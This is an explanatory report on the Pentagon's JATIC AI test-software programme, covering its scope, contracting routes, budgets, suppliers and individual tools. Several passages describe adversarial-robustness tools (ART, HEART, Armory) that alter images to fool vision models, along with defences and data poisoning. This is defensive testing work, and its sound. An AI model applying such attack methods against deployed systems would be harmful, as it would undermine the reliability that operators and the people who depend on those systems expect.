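# JATIC, the Pentagon's AI testing software: contractors, contracts and budget

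## What JATIC is and which office pays for it

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a set of software tools for testing artificial intelligence models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) pays for it, and outside companies and laboratories build the tools. They are intended for engineers across the US military who must determine how well a model works before a commander or analyst relies on it. "Testing" here is short for test and evaluation, which means measuring whether a system meets its requirements and judging from the results whether it is fit for use.

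The Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, but the main public documents about JATIC predate the change.

### A test on blurred pictures

Suppose a contractor delivers an image classifier, a model that takes a picture as input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "bus". A tester has 1,000 pictures that the developers never used in training, each with a known correct label. The classifier labels 920 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 92%. The tester then uses software to blur the same 1,000 pictures, roughly as a shaking camera would, and runs the classifier again. This time it gets 690 right. (The numbers are hypothetical.)

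Accuracy has dropped by 23 percentage points, and the blur accounts for the drop because the pictures and labels are otherwise the same. By repeating the run at several strengths of blur, the tester can find the strength at which accuracy falls below what the programme requires. The result means little unless the blur resembles what a real sensor produces. *CDAO JATIC*, a web page from Kitware, one of the suppliers, describes a toolkit that for this reason matches its image changes to particular sensors.

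Other JATIC tools help a tester check whether the test data resemble the training data, look for wrong labels, or test the model on images that an adversary has altered to fool it. Most are Python libraries that use common formats for models, data and measurements, so a tester can combine them without rewriting each one. *JATIC Capability Demonstration* (Payne, 2025), filmed for CDAO in April 2024, shows two imagined users, a junior test engineer and an advanced AI developer, working on the same task of finding and labelling objects in VisDrone, a public collection of drone images.

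### What the first round covered

CDAO divides AI testing into four levels, from lowest to highest: the model by itself, as in the blur example; the model inside a larger system; the system together with the people who operate it; and the whole on a realistic mission against a realistic adversary. JATIC belongs to the lowest level. "We are focused entirely on AI Model Testing," the office wrote in its February 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*. It explained that tools for testing models are useful across many missions and systems, and that the later stages of testing need domain-specific knowledge.

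Within model testing, CDAO began with computer vision, and with two tasks only. One is image classification. The other is object detection, in which a model must locate each object in a picture as well as label it. CDAO's November 2022 call to industry, whose text IC News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge* reproduces, put these areas out of scope:

- natural language processing, autonomous agents and every other kind of AI besides computer vision;
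- testing of whole systems, of people working with machines, and of operational missions;
- monitoring of models "at the edge", meaning on devices in the field;
- modelling and simulation environments.

CDAO acknowledged gaps in these areas and left them to other programmes or to later years of JATIC. MITRE's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability*, a project description from October 2023, still offers graduate students tools only for classification and object detection, and the February 2024 slides list those two tasks as the initial focus.

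JATIC's exclusion of language models matters more now than it did in 2022. Its tools are built around pictures of vehicles and do not by themselves help anyone test language models. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a House subcommittee that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for such models, had drawn over 1.4 million users in five months (Michael 2026, *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*).

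The name JATIC once covered more than software for testing models. In August 2022, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, a set of slides from CDAO's test chief (Elliott, 2022), grouped six resources under the name, including a supply of test data, work on testing autonomous systems and a purchasing arrangement for testing services. Three months later, the call to industry described JATIC as a suite of software tools. Either the programme had narrowed or CDAO was advertising only one part of it, but it is unclear from these two documents which.

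### Why CDAO wanted shared tools

CDAO based its case for JATIC on a survey of Pentagon programmes. Its slides quote the survey report as finding "widespread interest" in department-wide infrastructure for testing AI, and a "consistent desire" for central support even among programmes already investing in their own testing. The slides do not give the number of programmes surveyed, the date of the survey or the amount programmes were spending on their own testing.

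That is thin evidence, and it comes from the office that wanted to build the shared tools. Kitware also calls testing in the department "quite fragmented", with programmes developing tools that may not work together, but the company earns money from fixing the problem. Elliott's slides are better evidence. They show at least some duplication: a company and a university laboratory had each built a system for running tests on video models, and both systems had already been used in Pentagon work.

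CDAO named three problems that a common toolset should address:

1. The department's AI testers lacked maturity and knowledge of the field.
2. Tools were hard to scale across the department's many computing environments, platforms and missions.
3. There were too few tools for operationally realistic conditions.

JATIC's design matches these problems fairly closely. It has ready-made libraries because CDAO wanted working-level testers with no AI expertise to reach what it called an "80-90% solution". The common formats address the second problem, and the realistic image changes address the third. CDAO also saw JATIC as a bridge between research projects and the offices that buy systems for the armed services. The research projects had produced promising test methods, but in immature software. The buying offices had demand for AI but little expertise or central investment to draw on.

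### From JAIC to CDAO

The idea of a common test tool is older than CDAO. The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 under its Chief Information Officer. By 2020 JAIC had a testing team and a test harness, which is software that feeds inputs to a model and records the outputs. The team planned to eventually open the harness to testers across the department. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that in February 2021 JAIC was moving away from building AI products and towards preparing the rest of the department to adopt them, so shared testing fit its new role much better than its old one.

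In December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of CDAO as JAIC's successor. CDAO also took in the Defense Digital Service, the Chief Data Officer and a data platform called Advana, according to its *Organization* page. JAIC ceased to exist in 2022. CDAO ranked higher than JAIC because its head reported directly to the deputy secretary, who runs the department day to day. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) treats that reporting line as a sign that AI had gained priority. JATIC took shape under this arrangement.

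### The August 2025 realignment

The direct line ended on August 14, 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that put CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the post Michael holds. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise*, Feinberg wanted one official in charge of AI strategy, development and implementation, closer ties between research and deployment, clearer long-term responsibility for the big AI platforms, and simpler management. He gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy and 120 days to recommend what should happen to Advana and to Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and targeting. DefenseScoop's account of the memo does not mention JATIC.

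Supporters of the move thought the Pentagon had too many separate offices. Michael told Congress that its innovation bodies had worked with "disparate strategies" and needless duplication. Mike Brown, who once ran one of those bodies, the Defense Innovation Unit, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* that the organisations had multiplied until the result "became confusing".

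Critics thought the problem was instead getting the armed services to use AI that already worked. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, JAIC's first director, argued in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025) that taking an office away from the deputy secretary signals to the force that AI is not a priority, whatever the intent. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that CDAO's projects would now have to go through the ordinary administrative and budget process, which they thought had held adoption back before. They contrasted this with a command-and-control programme that CDAO led while it still reported directly to the deputy secretary, and which reached a first working version in eighteen months. A defence official told reporters that the move would add no layers of review.

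Both sides have a stake, since Radha Plumb used to run CDAO and Michael gained control of it. The critics also have a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which once reported to the same under secretary. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials reportedly thought the arrangement "impeded its influence". Congress then ordered that the unit's director report directly to the Secretary. By May 2026, the unit was also under Michael's leadership.

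Later evidence has favoured the supporters, at least on speed. Andrew Mapes, then CDAO's acting deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had let the office work "much more quickly", and the growth of GenAI.mil suggests that the AI effort has not stalled. But giving office staff a chatbot is easier than changing how weapons programmes test their models, and hardly anyone in the dispute discussed testing.

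The change could help or hurt JATIC, though both effects are inferred. Its new parent also oversees the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, whose research produced some of the early tools, and the Test Resource Management Center, which supports the department's test facilities. That should make it easier to bring in research. But JATIC also has to persuade the services' buying offices to adopt the tools, and a loss of standing would make that harder.

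### Who runs AI testing in late 2026

No single office does. For JATIC itself, the responsible body is almost certainly the Super Intelligence Office, though this too is an inference. When the Pentagon announced the new name on November 13, 2026, it promised that existing programmes would continue without interruption. The summary in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) mentions Maven and a data platform by name, but not JATIC. ("Department of War" has been the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025.)

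Who runs JATIC inside the office is less clear. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found only two officials on the office's leadership page in late November: Cameron Stanley, who heads it, and Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons did not provide a current account of the office's structure. The best recent clue is in *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. CDAO officials told GAO's auditors that a Responsible AI Division was tasked with building trust in AI through assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring. In 2022, Elliott had shown testing and responsible AI as separate halves of CDAO's assurance work. The division may since have absorbed the test directorate that started JATIC, but GAO does not confirm this.

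As of February 2026, CDAO had filled three of its ten authorised responsible AI positions, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the GAO report, adds that CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it restructured after the realignment. These positions cover responsible AI as a whole, so the figures don't show how many people work on JATIC.

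Outside CDAO, each weapons or software programme plans its own tests under general Pentagon instructions. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) explains that CDAO's guidance on AI supplements those instructions. The Department of Defense's office for developmental testing published *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook with a section on CDAO's frameworks. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must judge whether the operational testing of major programmes is adequate. None of these arrangements requires a programme to use JATIC.

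Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 calls for another body, a team under the head of CDAO to assess AI models across the department. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives deadlines of June 2026 for setting up the team and June 2027 for a common framework with testing procedures. Assessments of major systems are due by 2028, and the team ends by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. The framework could give programmes a reason to adopt shared tools, though the law's published summaries do not mention JATIC.

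### Three terms from contracts and budgets

An *other transaction agreement* is a legally binding defence agreement, often for a prototype, that is exempt from most standard federal procurement rules. The Pentagon can sign one broad agreement and then make separate awards under it, called project agreements, each to one supplier for one piece of work. The Pentagon hired JATIC's suppliers partly through project agreements. Kitware credits its funding to one under Tradewind, a process for buying AI prototypes that the Pentagon set up in 2021 and now usually calls Tradewinds.

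A *blanket purchase agreement* is a standing arrangement that lets agencies order from approved suppliers. Whatever its ceiling, it commits no money until an agency places an order. CDAO manages one for AI testing services with an Army contracting office. Any federal agency may use it without a fee, according to Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*.

A *program element* is a numbered line in the defence budget for research and development money. The Pentagon explains each line to Congress in a volume called a justification book. One line may contain several projects, so its total is an upper limit on what any one project received from it, and can be many times the amount that project received.

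## How the work was bought

The agreement behind JATIC's known awards predates JATIC's call to industry. On January 20, 2021, Army Contracting Command – Rock Island, an Army purchasing office acting for JAIC, signed an other transaction agreement with the Indiana Innovation Institute (IN3), a nonprofit in Bloomington. JAIC announced that IN3 would set up and manage a "prototype business process", called Tradewind, for buying AI quickly. Inside Indiana Business' *IN3 Awarded DoD Contract for AI Technologies* puts the initial funding at $2.5 million, with another $2.6 million for Tradewind's portal and website. Neither amount is part of the cost of JATIC's tools.

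IN3's role makes JATIC's awards harder to find. Mercury Systems' *Consortia and OTAs*, a supplier's list of consortium agreements, lists Tradewind as an agreement that the Pentagon runs through a consortium managed by IN3. A consortium manager recruits members, advertises work to them and passes on most of the money. The federal award database can therefore show the manager's name where the supplier's should be. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit of how the Pentagon uses these agreements, checked 2,431 consortium records from fiscal years 2023 and 2024 and found that 395 wrongly listed the manager as the company doing the work. When officials add a project by modifying the original agreement, the database cannot record the supplier's name.

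IN3 changed its name to the Applied Research Institute (ARI) between October 2022 and February 2023, according to *DOD CDAO Updates Open Call for Tech Proposals* (Bennet, 2023). CDAO was seeking JATIC's suppliers during those months. It is unclear how the Army recorded JATIC's awards, but a search for "Kitware" or "MetroStar" could miss an award listed under IN3 or ARI. ARI still manages the Tradewind marketplace, a standing call for AI products, under terms that took effect on May 1, 2026, according to a federal notice copied by FedOps.

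### From the call to an award

CDAO opened its JATIC call on November 21, 2022 and closed it on January 3, 2023 (Bennet 2022). Companies had six weeks to respond, including Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year. CDAO wanted suppliers to develop prototypes in fiscal year 2023, which ended in September 2023. Successful prototypes would be "matured and productionized", according to the text IC News reproduced, so CDAO already had a later stage in mind. That text gives no budget, number of awards or selection procedure.

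The best guide to the procedure is another, comparable CDAO call, which sought ways to measure how far troops trust AI systems. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*, a company first sent a two-page "discovery paper" on the value of its idea, the effect on operations and the demand from users. CDAO evaluated the papers and could invite companies to pitch to contracting officers. It could then sign prototype agreements with one or more of them, and production awards might follow. JATIC's call may have differed in the details, but it also sought prototypes and offered the successful ones a further stage.

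### The known awards

Suppliers' press releases are the main public evidence of who won the work. Wade (2023) announced an award to MetroStar, an IT contractor, and Quansight, a data science firm. Kitware (2023, 2024) announced two more awards.

| Announced | Supplier | Value | Period | Agreement named in the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2023 | MetroStar with Quansight | Not given | One-year base period | None |
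| December 19, 2023 | Kitware | $1.7 million | Not given | Tradewind Project Agreement |
| November 7, 2024 | Kitware, Phase II | $2.2 million | One year | Tradewind Project Agreement |

The December 2023 release probably announces Kitware's Phase I JATIC award, although it does not mention JATIC. It describes open source software for testing computer vision models, including by simulating changes in a camera's settings. Kitware later continued this work under JATIC's name. The release also cites the same kind of agreement as the Phase II release. If this inference is right, Kitware's announced JATIC awards total $3.9 million. Other suppliers had different tasks, so this total cannot be used to estimate what they received.

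Kitware's JATIC page gives a one-year period for Phase II and says Phase I is complete. A "base period" like MetroStar's usually implies that the government may extend the work, but the release mentions no extension or phases.

The dates in the table may not be the days the agreements were signed. Companies often announce awards late, so each date shows only that the award existed by then. MetroStar's release came nearly nine months after the call opened and about six weeks before fiscal year 2023 ended. Kitware's first release came after the fiscal year ended, so either the schedule slipped or Kitware waited to publicise its award.

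IBM's case is less clear. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a page on IBM's tools for testing models against attack, describes one of them as created "in collaboration with" JATIC. That wording does not establish how CDAO paid for the work or how much of it CDAO paid for. The page gives no award date or value, and IBM does not seem to have announced either.

There is a similar gap after Phase II. Kitware's account of JATIC stops there, and it is unclear whether a third phase or a production award followed. If Kitware's year of Phase II work began around the time of the announcement, it ended in about November 2025, three months after the Pentagon moved CDAO under its research and engineering chief.

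### Was this small-business research money?

Readers could reasonably mistake a software company's $2.2 million "Phase II contract" for an award from the federal Small Business Innovation Research programme, which also numbers its stages. Companies in that programme normally use Phase I to show that an idea is feasible and Phase II to develop it.

The evidence suggests that the Pentagon did not buy the work through the small-business programme. Both of Kitware's releases carry a notice that the government sponsored the work "under the Tradewind Project Agreement", and neither mentions the small-business programme. The first award, at $1.7 million, is also much larger than a normal Phase I award in that programme, which is worth a few hundred thousand dollars at most. IBM is far too large to qualify, so if CDAO paid for IBM's tool, it did so by some other route.

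This settles, or nearly settles, the question for Kitware, but not for every supplier. MetroStar's release does not name the type of agreement, and a smaller company could have used a small-business award to develop something that later became part of JATIC. None of the announcements above identifies such an award. Searching the programme's own award records company by company would be the way to check.

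### What the law requires

Small businesses do have a place in the law on prototype agreements, which may add to the confusion. Under the statute, as GAO summarises it, a prototype can be a proof of concept, a model or a new use of commercial technology for defence, among other things. The Pentagon may use an other transaction agreement to pay for one only if the project meets at least one of four conditions:

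- at least one nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- industry and government share the cost in a specified way;
- a senior procurement executive approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

A "nontraditional" contractor need not be small or new. GAO describes such contractors as firms that do not typically do business with the government, but in its table of the largest recipients it lists Microsoft and AstraZeneca as nontraditional. The JATIC suppliers did not disclose in their releases which condition their awards met.

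The law also lets the Pentagon give a prototype's supplier the production work without a new competition if the Pentagon awarded the prototype agreement competitively, the agreement provided for a follow-on, and the supplier completed the prototype successfully. For the production work, the Pentagon can use either a standard contract or a second other transaction agreement.

CDAO's promise to put successful JATIC prototypes into production fits this shortcut well, and an open call is the natural way to meet the competition requirement. But Kitware's Phase II was probably a second round of prototype work rather than a production award. Kitware describes it as continued development and maintenance of two toolkits, to move them into more operational settings, and again cites a project agreement.

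### The testing-services agreement is a different purchase

In January 2022 the same Army office set up a blanket purchase agreement for AI testing services on JAIC's behalf. JAIC announced 79 suppliers, 35 of them large businesses and 44 small. CDAO took over the agreement a few months later.

The services agreement could be mistaken for the JATIC contract. Elliott's 2022 slides listed a purchasing arrangement for testing services under the JATIC name. The agreement covers developing new AI testing tools as well as using existing ones. At least one JATIC supplier, MORSE, also won a spot on it, according to Defense News' *Pentagon taps LMI for AI data deal* (2022).

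The services agreement and JATIC are separate purchases. The agreement mainly lets agencies hire outside companies to test their AI. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services*, a one-page guide for buyers, lists services such as planning tests, preparing data sets and testing with users. JATIC produces software that an agency's own testers can run. Orders under the services agreement also follow the standard federal procurement rules, from which Tradewind's project agreements are largely exempt. When JAIC sought bids in February 2021, Nextgov described the services contract and Tradewind as distinct efforts. An agency could in principle order JATIC-related work through the services agreement, but there is no known example.

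#### Two ceilings and no known spending

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) sets a maximum of $249,548,124 for the whole agreement over its life and $15 million for each order. Some reports give the $15 million order limit as the ceiling for the whole agreement.

JAIC contributed to the confusion by announcing a ceiling of "up to $15M" for "each agreement award", which sounds like a cap on what each supplier could earn. The data site HigherGov, which copies federal award records, has both figures. *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*, its entry for the agreement as a whole, reports a ceiling of $15 million. *Blanket Purchase Agreement W52P1J22A0073*, its entry for one supplier, Scale AI, reports $249 million. The ordering guide is the better authority because CDAO wrote it for the officials who place the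 orders.

Neither figure measures spending, because agencies commit money only when they place orders. To order testing, an agency writes a description of the work, asks the approved suppliers for proposals, chooses one and pays from its own budget. A supplier that wins no orders earns nothing, even if it holds a place on a "$249 million contract" for five years.

That may be close to what happened. Both HigherGov entries show zero dollars committed. The entry for the whole agreement shows the five-year ordering period as 65% complete, so it dates from about spring 2025. Zero is surprising for an arrangement with 79 suppliers, but it is weak evidence because any federal agency may place an order, and a commercial copy of the records could easily fail to connect those orders to the parent agreement. According to Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*,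 the government reviewed its needs for the coming year and decided not to admit new suppliers in fiscal year 2025, which is a small clue about demand. The ordering period ends in late January 2027 unless CDAO renews it.

### Was it a good way to buy JATIC?

Supporters of other transaction agreements usually argue that they are faster and attract companies that would otherwise avoid the Pentagon, while critics argue that the government sees less of what it is paying for. GAO's September 2025 audit is the best evidence on both arguments, but its detailed cases are 18 weapons projects, chosen in a way that does not allow generalisation. These projects, which include missiles and satellites, are also very different from JATIC's Python libraries.

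Officials told GAO that companies typically have one to two months to submit proposals for these agreements, compared with three to six months for a standard contract. Army officials said internal reviews were also at least two months shorter. One Space Force team buying software for missile-warning satellites cut two to three months from a selection process it had expected to take five, partly by hearing oral presentations. But awards took anywhere from about one month to 16 months across GAO's cases. The Pentagon's guide says it is a myth that these agreements are always quicker, because every term is open to negotiation, which takes time.

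JATIC took nearly nine months from the opening of the call to MetroStar's announcement, which is in the middle of GAO's range. As a rough comparison, the testing-services agreement, bought under the standard rules, took eleven and a half months, from the Army's request for bids on February 11, 2021 to the awards on January 27, 2022. SAM Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021), a copy of the federal notice, shows that officials postponed the awards to late November because so many companies had applied. HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021) records a second postponement to December, and officials missed that date too.

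So JATIC's route was perhaps three months faster, which is a small advantage given that the other purchase ended with 79 suppliers. CDAO also expected that, once the services agreement existed, an agency could complete an order under it in less than 90 days. If that promotional estimate is roughly right, a standing agreement under the ordinary rules could have been the quicker way to buy a single tool. It would have been a poorer fit for prototypes whose final form nobody knew, because the terms of an other transaction agreement are easier to adapt as the work changes.

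The argument that flexible terms attract new suppliers is even weaker in JATIC's case. Kitware had already worked for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. MetroStar advertises its work for dozens of federal agencies, and IBM is well known to government buyers. Quansight, whose staff help maintain widely used open source libraries, is closer to the kind of firm that flexible terms should attract, though it came in alongside an established contractor. JATIC may have had other suppliers that were newcomers, but the known awards do not show that flexible terms attracted them.

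About 94% of the money the Pentagon as a whole committed through these agreements from fiscal year 2021 to 2024 went to projects that reported significant participation by a nontraditional contractor. GAO found that the department did not know how much of that money, some $59 billion, reached the nontraditional contractors themselves.

The critics have a point about cost. Standard contracts can require a supplier to follow federal accounting standards and justify its price with data. Other transaction agreements often omit these protections unless an official negotiates to include them. One official who had signed such an agreement for production told GAO that the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract. Some agreements also let the supplier withdraw without the government's consent. Ten of the 18 weapons projects planned to switch to standard contracts for production,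 partly to protect against such risks, according to officials.

These dangers are modest for JATIC. An overcharge of 20% on Kitware's Phase II award would have cost taxpayers about $370,000, a small sum by Pentagon standards. Officials also told GAO that the shortcut to production is easier to use for small projects, such as a software prototype, than for large weapons. An other transaction agreement was a defensible choice for work of this size and uncertainty.

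Public accountability is the larger worry. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made these agreements the default for programmes on the Pentagon's software acquisition track. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in their use by that December, but they already accounted for over $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. The department still struggles to track what happens to the prototypes. For fiscal year 2023 it counted 48 standard production contracts that followed prototype agreements, but GAO found that only seven of them were standard production contracts. GAO recommended better tracking of these contracts and of the consortium members who do the work. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO lists both recommendations as open. If CDAO has since moved a JATIC tool into production under a standard contract, the public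 award data may not link that contract to the prototype.

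## Who builds the software and what each supplier delivers

The fullest public list of JATIC's tools is in the February 2024 slides, where CDAO named eleven tools from seven developers. It shows the tools as they stood about a year after the call to industry closed. An asterisk marks tools that CDAO described as existing open source software, which anyone may read, use and change. CDAO did not state which developers had awards, so the last column relies on other evidence.

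| Developer | Tools on the 2024 list | Function | Evidence of a JATIC award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitware | XAI Toolkit*, Natural Robustness Toolkit | Show which parts of a picture a model relied on; simulate camera effects | Company announcement and agreement number |
| ARiA | Dataset analysis metrics library | Compare data sets and measure their complexity | Agreement number |
| Two Six Technologies | Armory* | Run repeatable tests of attacks and defences | Agreement number |
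| Quansight | Nebari* | Shared platform for data science | MetroStar's announcement |
| IBM | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* | Supply attacks and defences | Joint work, but no known award |
| MIT | jatic toolbox, rAI Toolbox* | Define common formats; alter test pictures | CDAO support through an Air Force contract |
| MORSE Corp | Terminus, RealLabel, Gradient | Split data, find wrong labels, produce reports | None known |

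MetroStar is missing from the list, although it had announced its award with Quansight six months earlier.

### Who had an award

Credits in the software fill some of the gaps left by the press releases. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) cites agreement 519TC-23-9-2032, and ARiA's data tool, DataEval, cites W519TC-23-9-2033. Both credit CDAO. Two Six Technologies' Armory-library cites W519TC2392035 and labels it "US Army (JATIC)". ARiA and Two Six are therefore documented suppliers, although the value of their awards is unknown.

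The numbers are nearly consecutive, which suggests that one Army office issued them as a batch. In the Pentagon's numbering, "23" is the fiscal year and the "9" after it normally marks an other transaction agreement. Fiscal 2023 ended in September, so Kitware probably had its agreement by then and waited until December to announce it. The missing number, 2034, might belong to MetroStar or IBM, but that is a guess. Readers can search federal award data by these numbers as well as by company name.

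MIT contributes through Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre it runs for the Pentagon. The laboratory's *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)* credits CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering, and cites an Air Force contract whose number dates from fiscal year 2015. CDAO apparently used that existing contract to support the work, so it did not need to select the laboratory through the JATIC call.

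MORSE's role in JATIC is the hardest to establish. Mathes's *MORSE Corp Overview*, a pitch for an intelligence research programme, presents Terminus, RealLabel and Gradient as part of the company's own twelve-tool testing kit. CDAO may have adopted existing products or paid for them in some other way. MORSE received a $44.9 million award for AI testing methods in August 2022, three months before JATIC's call opened (SAM Daily, 2022). The award notice does not mention JATIC, and the sum is more than eleven times Kitware's announced JATIC total, so including it would badly distort any estimate of JATIC's costs.

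### Two tools from DARPA's research on deception

IBM and Two Six had worked together before JATIC, on the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran GARD to develop defences against broad categories of attack, because existing defences tended to stop only particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) among the programme's products.

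IBM started ART outside the programme. According to DARPA (2021), ART began as a way for academics to share work, and GARD was at the time expanding it with data sets and evaluation methods. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* says that IBM later donated ART to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source projects, and that IBM's team continued to lead development.

IBM wrote ART, which JATIC adopted, and also develops a smaller version for JATIC, the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART). IBM's *Introduction to HEART* describes it as a curated subset of ART's methods, adapted to military uses and to JATIC's common formats.

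Two Six's funding is better documented than IBM's. The company had a DARPA contract, followed by the JATIC agreement. According to Two Six Technologies' *Armory open-source strategy*, the company began its JATIC work in 2023 with a direct copy of the GARD version of Armory and expected to change it radically. It kept the new code on a closed server because CDAO had not fully decided how JATIC should handle open source. Two Six then proposed that the JATIC version replace the older one in public, and the replacement went ahead.

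JATIC's awards cover only part of what the government paid for the tools, because some of the development came earlier. Armory's code dates from 2019, so DARPA had paid for years of work on it before CDAO spent anything. Kitware's two toolkits also grew out of earlier government research, one for DARPA and the other for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

### What goes in and what comes out

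A tester would normally start with the data. Terminus splits a data set into parts for training, validation and testing, in a way meant to keep subgroups fairly represented in each. RealLabel compares a model's answers with the recorded labels and flags labels that may be wrong.

DataEval takes images, labels or numerical summaries of images, and warns about duplicates, outliers, bias or differences between two data sets. In a sample run on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images, it returns three pairs of near-identical images. Duplicates can inflate a model's test score, because a model may do well on an image it has effectively seen before.

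A tester could use Kitware's NRTK for the blur test described earlier. It takes a picture and settings such as focal length or the amount of camera shake, and returns the picture as that camera might have recorded it. Because the simulation is based on physics, engineers can also try a camera that nobody has built yet. The first stable release, *v1.0.0*, offers 27 kinds of alteration, 12 of which are general ones such as blur, noise and contrast. It handles only still images, which is a limitation for a military that collects so much drone video. NRTK partly overlaps with MIT's rAI Toolbox, which also alters pictures.

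HEART and Armory alter a model's inputs to try to fool it. HEART uses ART's methods to alter test pictures and measure how the model performs on them. Armory also relies on ART for its attacks, but organises the whole experiment. It tests the model on normal pictures, then on attacked ones, and then with a defence switched on, and gives scores such as accuracy for each stage. Two Six Technologies gives image compression as an example of a defence, since it can filter out some of the fine detail that an attack adds. Armory specialises in attacks on a finished model's inputs. Two Six had planned but not yet added support for "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

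Kitware's explanation toolkit, XAITK, takes a picture and a model and returns a heat map of the regions that most affected the model's answer. Kitware was exploring its use on NRTK's altered pictures to see what a model was relying on when it failed. Gradient turns results from Python into a PowerPoint report, which the officials who decide whether to field a system are much more likely to read than code.

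### How tools from different suppliers fit together

Without a common format, a tester must write code to translate between tools. Ten tools that all exchange data with one another could need 45 translators, one for each pair, but only ten adapters if they all support the same format.

MIT's Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering (MAITE) provides that format. It is almost certainly the "jatic toolbox" of the 2024 list under a new name, since the descriptions nearly match. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* defines five kinds of component:

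- a dataset, which returns a picture, its correct answer and some background information;
- a data loader, which groups these items into batches;
- an augmentation, which changes a batch;
- a model, which takes the pictures and returns predictions;
- a metric, which compares the predictions with the correct answers.

For each kind, MAITE defines a Python protocol, which specifies the functions a component must offer and the types of data that go in and out. A supplier's component qualifies if it has the right functions, even if the supplier did not build it from MAITE's code. A program called a type checker can compare the component with the protocol before anyone runs a test.

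In the blur test, the dataset would be the 1,000 pictures, the augmentation would be NRTK's camera shake, the model would be the contractor's classifier, and the metric would be accuracy. Kitware's *JATIC Interoperability* describes adapters for this use. To try another model, the tester replaces only that component.

However, the type checker cannot detect data that have the right type but the wrong meaning. DataEval's instructions call for images stored in the order height, width, colour, but a widely used image library puts colour first. Both are arrays of numbers, so checking types alone would not catch the difference. MAITE also lacks a standard way to assemble the components into a complete test, which makes tests harder for others to reproduce. Among the JATIC tools, HEART, NRTK and DataEval are advertised as supporting MAITE, but Two Six describes wrapping models in Armory's own interface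 and does not mention MAITE.

### RAVEN, for offices without an AI platform

The Python libraries work best for an organisation that already has a system for storing models, running jobs and tracking results, such as the commercial products Databricks and SageMaker. For organisations without such a system, CDAO offered RAVEN in its 2024 slides, a ready-made platform built from open source tools. RAVEN stores data and models, runs the steps of a test in order, records each experiment and displays the results. It can also divide work among several graphics processors. CDAO intended offices to be able to install it quickly on a commercial cloud, their own servers, a supercomputer or a single local machine.

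CDAO did not name RAVEN's developer. MetroStar and Quansight are the most likely candidates, because MetroStar's *Integrating AI into Government Agencies* describes a JATIC testing platform with nearly the same functions as RAVEN, and Quansight's Nebari is the same general type of platform. But MetroStar calls its contribution Onyx and does not mention RAVEN. It is unclear whether any office still uses RAVEN.

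A newer application, OpenTeams' *checkmaite*, meets part of the same need by letting analysts run tests from several suppliers' tools through one interface. OpenTeams, which was not on the 2024 list, maintains checkmaite and says it created the application because of JATIC, but gives no award number. It built checkmaite to connect all of JATIC's tools, but its *Using JATIC tools* covers only DataEval, NRTK and XAITK, so testers who also want to simulate attacks would have to find instructions elsewhere.

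### The suite in late 2026

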